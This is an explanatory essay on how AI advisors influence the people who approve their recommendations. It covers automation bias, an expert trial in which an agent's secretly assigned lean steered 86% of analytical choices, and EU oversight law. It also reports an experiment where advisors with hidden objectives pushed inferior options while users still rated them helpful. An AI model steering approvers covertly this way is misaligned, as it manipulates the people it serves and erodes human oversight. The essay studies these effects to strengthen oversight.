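# How an AI advisor should present recommendations so that the people who approve them keep independent judgment

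## What does it mean for an approver to judge independently?

An AI advisor studies a matter and recommends what to do about it. The approver is the person with the authority to accept, change or refuse the recommendation. Recruiters are approvers when they review an AI-generated shortlist, as are credit officers when they study a risk score before signing a loan. Organisations keep a person in this role to stop bad recommendations and to leave choices about what matters with someone who is accountable for them. Both purposes depend on the approver's judgment being in some sense independent of the advisor's.

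### A worn bridge bearing

Suppose a city engineer is responsible for a road bridge with a worn bearing, one of the parts that support the deck. The city's AI advisor has reviewed inspection reports, sensor readings, traffic counts and contractors' prices, and it recommends replacing the bearing now, which the city can't do without the engineer's signature. The city could instead make a partial repair, or leave the bearing in place and monitor it.

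Suppose the advisor reports the following figures, which are invented and no guide to real bridges.

| Option | Price | Chance of a sudden failure within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | €40,000 | 4% |
| Partial repair | €300,000 | 1.5% |
| Replace now | €900,000 | 0.5% |

The measured wear and the contractors' quotes are facts the engineer can check today by sending someone to the bridge or calling the contractors. The percentages are forecasts. No inspection can confirm a 4% chance, but a city with many bridges can compare the chances its advisor stated with the failures that followed. Measurement can't settle how much a sudden failure matters, because that depends on how people weigh the danger to those on the bridge, the detours, and the other repairs the city could no longer fund.

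A little algebra shows how much hangs on the choice. Let L be the loss, in euros, that the city attaches to a sudden failure. The expected cost of an option is its price plus its chance of failure times L:

- Monitor: 40,000 + 0.04 × L
- Partial repair: 300,000 + 0.015 × L
- Replace now: 900,000 + 0.005 × L

Monitoring has the lowest expected cost when L is below €10.4 million, partial repair when L is between €10.4 million and €60 million, and replacement when L is above €60 million. So if the options are compared by expected cost, an engineer who approves "replace now" is putting the cost of a sudden failure at €60 million or more, even if the advisor's report never gives that figure and the engineer doesn't notice the assumption.

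A judgment call is a decision on which the evidence leaves more than one defensible answer. The bridge decision is one, since reasonable people could put L at 30 million or 80 million, or refuse to combine human safety and traffic delays in a single sum. Ordinary wording tends to hide judgment calls. For example, "The bearing has reached the end of its service life" combines a measurement with a forecast and somebody's view of how much risk is too much, but it reads like a measurement alone.

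### Authority and influence

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The engineer who has the last word on the bridge has formal authority but may not have real authority. In the paper's model, a principal with formal authority learns the payoffs of the possible projects with probability E, and a subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate's proposal decides the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e.

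If the engineer is the principal and has time to look properly into one recommendation in five, and the advisor has an informed proposal nine times in ten, she approves 72% of decisions (0.8 × 0.9) on the advisor's word. She can refuse any of them, but rubber-stamping is rational when she knows less than the advisor, because in the model an uninformed principal gains on average by accepting and risks a worse result by choosing for herself. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and both are common wherever an AI system produces recommendations faster than people can read them.

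Their subordinates are human, with private interests such as an easier project or a better career. The argument also applies to an AI advisor without such interests, as long as the approver knows less than the advisor and the advisor's lean (the option it favours, whether or not it says so) sometimes differs from what the approver would choose if she knew as much. The lean could differ, for example, because it rests on an unstated assumption that a bridge failure would cost €60 million.

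Perceived skill has a similar effect. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI systems gain informal authority when people believe they are more competent, and that a hierarchy can form that isn't on any organisation chart.

The advisor also influences the decision before it recommends anything, because it chooses what to examine, which options to list and what to put first. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that in research teams, whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives are shown can shape a decision without any right to approve it. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, the technology executive Tony Bader describes the same effect in business, where the system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default before anyone clicks "approve". Bader offers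 no measurements, but the bridge figures show that an advisor can have this effect without stating anything false. If the engineer values a sudden failure at €30 million, partial repair has an expected cost of €750,000, replacement €1.05 million and monitoring €1.24 million, so she would choose partial repair. If the advisor leaves partial repair off the list, she will reason correctly from accurate numbers and approve replacement, the cheaper of the two remaining options.

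Organisations can also make it hard for approvers to use their formal authority, in ways that a better-written recommendation would do little to fix. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes how Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Staff had the authority to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

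### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The engineer shows it if she normally compares the wear reading with the inspection photographs but skips this step because the advisor has already given a figure. The *TechDispatch* cites 1999 work by Skitka on people who followed an automated recommendation even when it conflicted with their training or other information they had.

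Anchoring happens when a figure or answer people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it, and it can affect even someone who checks. An engineer who has read that replacement will close the bridge for 140 days may count the stages of the work herself and arrive at 130, when she would have arrived at 100 without the advisor's figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions while seeing an algorithm's score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, which the book attributes to anchoring on the number.

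Researchers often measure the pull of advice on a numerical estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the engineer first estimates 100 days, the advice is 140 and her final estimate is 130, the weight is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change her estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she overshoots it.

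The formula needs a first estimate made before the advice arrived, so it cannot be applied to an engineer who read the report first. It is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It measures how far an estimate moved toward the advice, not whether the move made it more accurate. She should have moved further than she did if the closure lasts 145 days, but stayed near her first estimate if it lasts 105. The formula also doesn't work for a choice between options, because there is no distance from "monitor" to "replace". For those choices, experimenters can use the flip rate, which is the change in how often approvers choose an option when the experimenter switches the advisor from leaning against it to leaning for it.

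Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, or giving it more weight than it deserves. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, or giving it too little weight. Both definitions assume that there is a right answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports a trial that randomly assigned the lean of an AI agent working with professional analysts. It points out that the standard approach to overreliance makes this assumption, and that many of the decisions now left to experts have no right answer.

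In the bridge case, the terms fit some parts of the decision better than others. An engineer who accepts a misread gauge has clearly over-relied. So has one who accepts a badly calibrated forecast, though it may take years and many bridges to show it. But if she accepts a €60 million valuation that she would not have chosen herself, nobody can mark the result as an error. The problem is that the valuation was hers to make and she did not make it, which a study that scores only accuracy will miss.

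### What independence is, and is not

How often an approver says no is a poor measure of independent judgment. Suppose an advisor is right on 95 questions of fact out of 100. An approver who rejects 20 of its answers must have rejected at least 15 correct ones. Approval can also be consistent with independence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal in full control chooses her preferred project, which may well be the one her subordinate proposed.

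High agreement between an approver and an AI advisor is weak evidence of whether the approver judges independently. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, deployed a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and left officers to decide between custody and rehabilitation. The *TechDispatch* treats the case as classic automation bias because the officers frequently followed the tool. But they may have read the same files and reached the same view, and a count of agreements cannot distinguish that from deference.

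An approver who learns something from the advisor and changes her mind because of it is using her judgment as she should. Ignoring the advice would not make her more independent. For example, an engineer who doesn't read the advisor's report also misses the sensor readings in it, so she decides with less evidence.

A more useful test asks what the approver could do and would do:

- She can give reasons of her own for the decision.
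- She would notice an error that lies within her competence.
- She would decide otherwise if the evidence were otherwise.

An approver's reasons can be her own even if they came from the advisor, provided that she can connect them to the case and say why they outweigh the others. She needs to say more than "The report rates replacement highest." She could say, for example, "A failure here would cut off the hospital, so I accept a high price to avoid one," even if she first read about the hospital in the report.

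An approver should only be expected to catch errors within her competence. A bridge engineer should notice a wear reading of 16 millimetres when the photographs show about 6. It would be unreasonable to expect her to find a coding error in the advisor's forecasting model, so the city needs another check for that. Organisations can make her more likely to notice the errors she is able to catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system's answer is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers.

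The condition about evidence is the most demanding. In the bridge example, an engineer who puts the cost of a sudden failure at €30 million should choose partial repair if its chance of failure is 1.5%, because its expected cost is €750,000, compared with €1.05 million for replacement. If the chance of failure is 3%, the expected cost of partial repair rises to €1.2 million, and she should replace the bearing instead. If she would have signed whatever the report recommended in both cases, her decision did not depend on the figures. Her decision should also stay the same when the evidence is unchanged and only the advisor's preference changes.

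In the nearest published standard, Zheng and colleagues treat human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. Their framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested in real research settings. It describes the approver's situation and should be combined with the three conditions, which describe her judgment but don't protect her against omitted evidence. The engineer who never saw the partial repair could give reasons, spot a false reading and respond to new figures, and the omission would still have determined the decision. Only the power to ask for further checks, and the habit of using it, offers any protection against such omissions.

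An approver's independence can also be partial, covering some parts of a decision but not others. The engineer may accept the failure forecasts without checking them, which is reasonable if the advisor's record is good, and still set the value of L herself. This division of labour is sensible as long as the report clearly separates the forecast from the valuation.

### What the law asks of overseers

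The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Here the article mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the city's advisor does.

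These duties are meant to make good oversight possible, but Article 14 sets no measure of whether an overseer judges independently, and someone who is aware of a bias can still be influenced by it. The article requires a separate check only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act divides responsibility for countering automation bias unevenly between the providers who build a system and the deployers who use it. In the bridge case, the city is the deployer, and it decides how many recommendations the engineer receives each week.

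As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Annex III includes critical infrastructure. Whether that heading covers an advisor on bridge repairs would depend on the annex's exact wording and on the system's role in keeping the bridge safe.

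## How far do people follow an AI's recommendation, and do they notice?

The Durham officers' agreement with their tool couldn't show whether they had deferred to it. An experimenter can test for deference by randomly choosing which option the advisor favors. If people choose an option more often when the advisor favors it, the advisor must have influenced them, because the random choice is unrelated to the facts of the case.

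### A trial with random leans

Herdagdelen and colleagues ran such a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. The trial tested whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption.

Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The board set the threshold at a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but did not say how to measure productivity. Participants therefore had to make four analytical decisions before making a recommendation. *AI advice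 and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Change over time in enrolled farms against change in the others | Direct comparison of the two groups, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
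| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Both options were defensible in every row. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

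Participants went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. They chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a flip rate of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, then on 72% of decisions the same person would have chosen differently had the coin flip that set the agent's lean landed the other way.

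The agent stated its view first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about seven times in a hundred. With about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, 17 points is about four people. The lean also raised by 23 points the share of participants who recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate, but that result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

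Participants do not appear to have kept control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is enough to push the estimate past the board's threshold, which largely determines the recommendation.

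The bridge advisor could likewise settle the decision about the repair without recommending anything, by choosing how many years to count and whose detours to include. A reviewer who looks only for errors wouldn't object, because neither choice is an error.

### What the analysts noticed

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's position had been fixed beforehand, and that people who followed the agent's lean every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

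Participants didn't mention the agent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they didn't notice its influence. An analyst who has to explain why she measured yield per hectare will normally talk about yields, and she can come to agree with an argument she first heard from someone else. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind comparing the effect to subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent argued openly and participants could ask for the opposing case.

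An organisation should worry more that many of these analysts would have had equally good reasons for the opposite choice if the coin had landed differently, so their written justifications would look fine either way. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals how much it influenced them.

People can also fail to notice when advice works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. These advisors raised the odds that participants would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful, depending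 on the advisor and the kind of decision. One option was better by design, so participants who moved toward an inferior one were making a mistake. Participants in the Greenfields trial weren't making a mistake, so they had even less to notice.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial covers one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. This left some room for fitting the analysis to early results, which is a much bigger concern for an effect of 17 points than for one of 72 points.

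The instruction to take a side is a more serious limit on how well the number applies to ordinary use. Without that instruction, an agent might argue less firmly or describe both options. It would still favor one, though. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. With 50 participants, the study could detect only a large difference between groups, so expertise may still offer some protection.

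The agent also seems to have been useful. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the researchers scored one analysis per person, the percentages correspond to 6 of 11 and 3 of 50. But the 11 people in the comparison group had chosen not to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or how seriously they took the task. The gap is large enough to suggest a real benefit, but its size can't be determined from this comparison.

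### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

An approver who lacks the knowledge to decide should be able to say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI affects whether people do, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because the language model they used got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

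In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers also assigned some participants to play for money. These participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined.

| Experiment | Participants | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
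| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment reminder at every question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake in experiments 2 to 4, participants with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Their average confidence in experiment 2 was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for participants without AI.

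Financial incentives helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In experiment 3, paid participants without AI got 27% of questions right and about 32% wrong, losing half a cent per question on average. Those with AI got 16% right and about 76% wrong, losing six cents per question.

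Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants could still have reasonably believed the AI was reliable. Under the payment rule, answering paid whenever a person thought she was more likely right than wrong, and someone used to good answers from AI could easily think so about a film question. The participants lacked a sense of which questions an AI tends to get wrong. Whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the advice is usually correct remains untested.

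### Experts with a right answer to find

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. According to the first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the estimates came from a working AI system, so the errors were realistic.

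The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but their automation-bias rate was about 7%. This rate counts cases where an expert had been right alone and then adopted a wrong answer from the AI. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11% by the same measure. Part of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because experts sometimes do worse on a second look at the same image even without AI, and the experiment included no second round without AI to measure this.

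The 7% and the 86% from the Greenfields trial measure different things, so they don't show that pathologists were twelve times more independent than data analysts. A reversal counts toward the 7% only if the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, while the 86% includes every decision that matched the lean, even those that would have matched it by chance. The AI's number influenced the pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, which is a closer comparison to the 86%. By contrast, Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice.

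While the pathologists could check the AI against an image, the 223 physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) could check it against the outcomes of their own decisions. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were false, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

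In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for all patients. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

By treating more of the "highly sensitive" patients, the physicians helped make the labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 0.7 + 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.65), against about 14 of the 30 others (0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.48). A physician who counted recoveries by label, without separating treated from untreated patients, would have seen apparent support for the AI's labels.

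That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, with 118 physicians. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not explicitly attributed to AI, so the effect may come from classifications in general. The physicians also knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the paper acknowledges that its results can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The ratings are harder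 to justify than the treatment choices, because by the end each physician had seen the outcomes of 60 cases.

Experts don't always rely too much on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight, and physicians in an experiment on sepsis improved on poor AI advice.

### Why people follow

An engineer might sign the advisor's "replace now" for several reasons, and each of them predicts something different about when she would stop signing.

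| Cause | Why she signs | What would make her follow less |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The advisor's argument convinces her | An equally good argument for another option |
| Saving effort | Checking would take the afternoon | Cheaper checking, or more to lose from an error |
| Reasonable trust | The advisor has usually been right | Evidence that it errs on cases like this one |
| Indifference | Several options seem acceptable to her | A reason to care which of them wins |

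The coin flip in the Greenfields trial shows that the agent's lean changed people's decisions, but not by which of these routes. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments may have been persuaded, or they may have gone along to save time and then used the arguments at hand when someone asked for reasons. Indifference can't easily explain the 60% who abandoned a side they had already taken, unless they held it loosely. An extra group whose agent stated its preference without arguing for it would have helped to separate persuasion from the other explanations.

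People can defer to an AI without hearing much of an argument. The film questions came with brief answers, the pathologists saw a percentage and the physicians saw a label, and people followed all of them. These tasks had correct answers, so they can't test whether people defer because they are indifferent between defensible options. The remaining explanations are effort and trust, which are hard to distinguish.

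When Marcoccia and colleagues added financial incentives, people consulted the AI less and did better, so part of the original deference came from not trying very hard. The researchers can't tell whether the rest came from trust, from people feeling less reluctant to commit to an answer, or from fluent wording affecting people's sense of what they know. In the pathology experiment, time pressure increased reliance on the AI. The experts may have been saving effort, but they also had good reason to trust their own estimates less when hurried.

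In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) observed effort-saving directly as twenty professionals completed a data-science hiring assessment with the same AI tool while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task down and scrutinise the output. Since participants chose how much to delegate, skill and motivation may explain part of the pattern. The pattern is still compatible with the Greenfields trial, where expertise made no reliable difference, because an expert who scrutinises an agent's output can find an invalid solution but won't find a fault in a defensible choice.

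To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter has to change what people believe about the advisor without changing the advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong on one type of sample. During the first phase, people told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples, compared with 20% for those told it was 80% correct and 13% for those told it was 20% wrong. The last two groups had the same information, so a rational estimate of the AI's reliability can't explain the difference between them.

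Two other experiments change only the apparent source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as a person's or an AI's. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish physicians a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy, presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test. These designs can show whether people treat AI differently from other sources, but not whether the trust people place in both is deserved.

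Indifference is the least alarming of these causes in a single decision, because an analyst who sees two acceptable methods and takes the agent's loses little. It becomes a problem when many analysts do the same with agents that tend to recommend the same method, as the 91% figure suggests they would. Ten teams could then report the same result and appear to have confirmed it ten times, even though they all used the same method because one model recommended it.

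## What is the approver's own judgment worth when the AI is usually right?

Many approvers face questions that have a right answer, and for them there is a serious case against independence. If the advisor is right more often than the approver, most of her overrides will make the decision worse, unless she can tell which of its answers are wrong. An organisation that cares only about results might do better to let the AI decide. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes these harmful overrides with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means making something worse by trying to improve it. The article cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60% accuracy, while an AI reached 80%.

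### Pairs that do worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone. When people alone were better than AI alone, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly concern approvers.

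Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of the AI was not generative. A later synthesis suggests that the problem has not faded, even though the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments scored the AI alone.

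Most of the older experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 on average, and without feedback they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the results are at most a hint that feedback helps. Feedback is also slow in some jobs, such as the bridge engineer's, where checking a five-year forecast would take five years.

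### What it takes to improve on a better advisor

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer. The approver alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 decisions, on average:

- both are right in 72 (0.8 × 0.9)
- only the AI is right in 18 (0.2 × 0.9)
- only the approver is right in 8 (0.8 × 0.1)
- both are wrong in 2 (0.2 × 0.1)

The AI and the approver are both right in 72 of 100 cases and disagree in 26. If the approver accepts every answer they agree on, her judgment matters only in those 26. Let q be the share of disagreements in which her final decision is right. The pair's accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.26q, which exceeds the AI's 0.90 only when q is above 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

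An approver who always defers to the AI picks the right side in about 69% of their disagreements (q = 0.18/0.26), and the pair scores 90%, the same as the AI alone. If she always keeps her own answer, the pair scores 80%. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, it scores 85%, and if she picks the right side every time, it scores 98%.

She improves on her own 80% once q, the share of disagreements in which she picks the right side, passes 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Between 31% and 69%, she does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which is the pattern in both syntheses. Catching 4 of the 8 AI errors she could catch gains her nothing over the AI alone if she also wrongly overrules it in just 4 of the 18 cases where only it was right.

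In one experiment in the 2024 review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, less than the 73% the AI scored alone. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on 48% of the reviews, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. To reach a joint score of 69%, people would have chosen the right answer in only about 60% of them. With the same interface and an AI that was also 73% accurate, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, approvers are least able to correct an AI advisor on the questions where it outperforms them most.

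The approver's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because both often read the same file and find the same cases hard. The table keeps their accuracies at 80% and 90% and changes only how often both are wrong.

| Both wrong, per 100 decisions | Only the AI right | Only the approver right | Share of disagreements she must get right to beat the AI | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
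| 2 (independent errors) | 18 | 8 | More than 69% | 98% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | More than 75% | 95% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | More than 86% | 92% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | She can't beat it | 90% |

In the bottom row, the approver is wrong every time the AI is wrong, so she can't correct any of its errors. An approver who lets the AI's answer shape hers moves down the table, even if her own accuracy improves. The gains near the top occur when the approver and the AI judge separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining separate diagnoses from doctors and AI systems gave more accurate results than either alone because their errors differed.

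### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts go wrong when they combine an AI's view with their own. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance of various conditions from chest X-rays. For some readings the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, for some the patient's clinical history, for some both and for some neither. The researchers scored each estimate against the averaged opinion of five senior chest specialists.

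The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists form a final estimate. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

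final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction added to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That alone would have wasted some of the benefit but still left them better informed than before, because they would have moved in the right direction. The harm arose because they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

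Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI says 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate seems to support her because it is three times the usual rate, and with the weights above she would raise her own to about 67%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, which would normally be a reason to lower hers. An advisor might prevent this mistake by stating which evidence its estimate shares with the approver's, though the experiment didn't test that.

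As long as radiologists combine evidence this way, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it is best to divide the cases between them and the AI. The AI should handle the cases it is confident about on its own, and radiologists should handle most of the others without seeing its prediction. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier that could only output probabilities, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. Even so, the experiment suggests that a good second opinion can leave an expert worse off.

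### Reasons that average accuracy leaves out

The approver may know something the AI doesn't. In the radiology experiment, clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought the estimates 4% closer to the specialists' view. The bridge engineer may know that a factory opening next year will double the lorry traffic. This is a weaker reason to rely on her judgment once someone can give the AI the missing fact, because the AI may then use it better than she would. She is still needed to notice that the fact is missing, which depends more on knowing the bridge well than on making her own forecast.

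Choices between values remain however accurate the AI becomes. Even with perfect forecasts, the city would have to decide how large a loss, in euros, to assign to a sudden failure. The city council could set that figure once, in public, and leave engineers to apply it. If engineers each chose their own, one might use €30 million and another €80 million, and two identical bridges would get different repairs. Even if the advisor correctly predicted the council's choice, a council that simply adopted the prediction would not have weighed the values itself.

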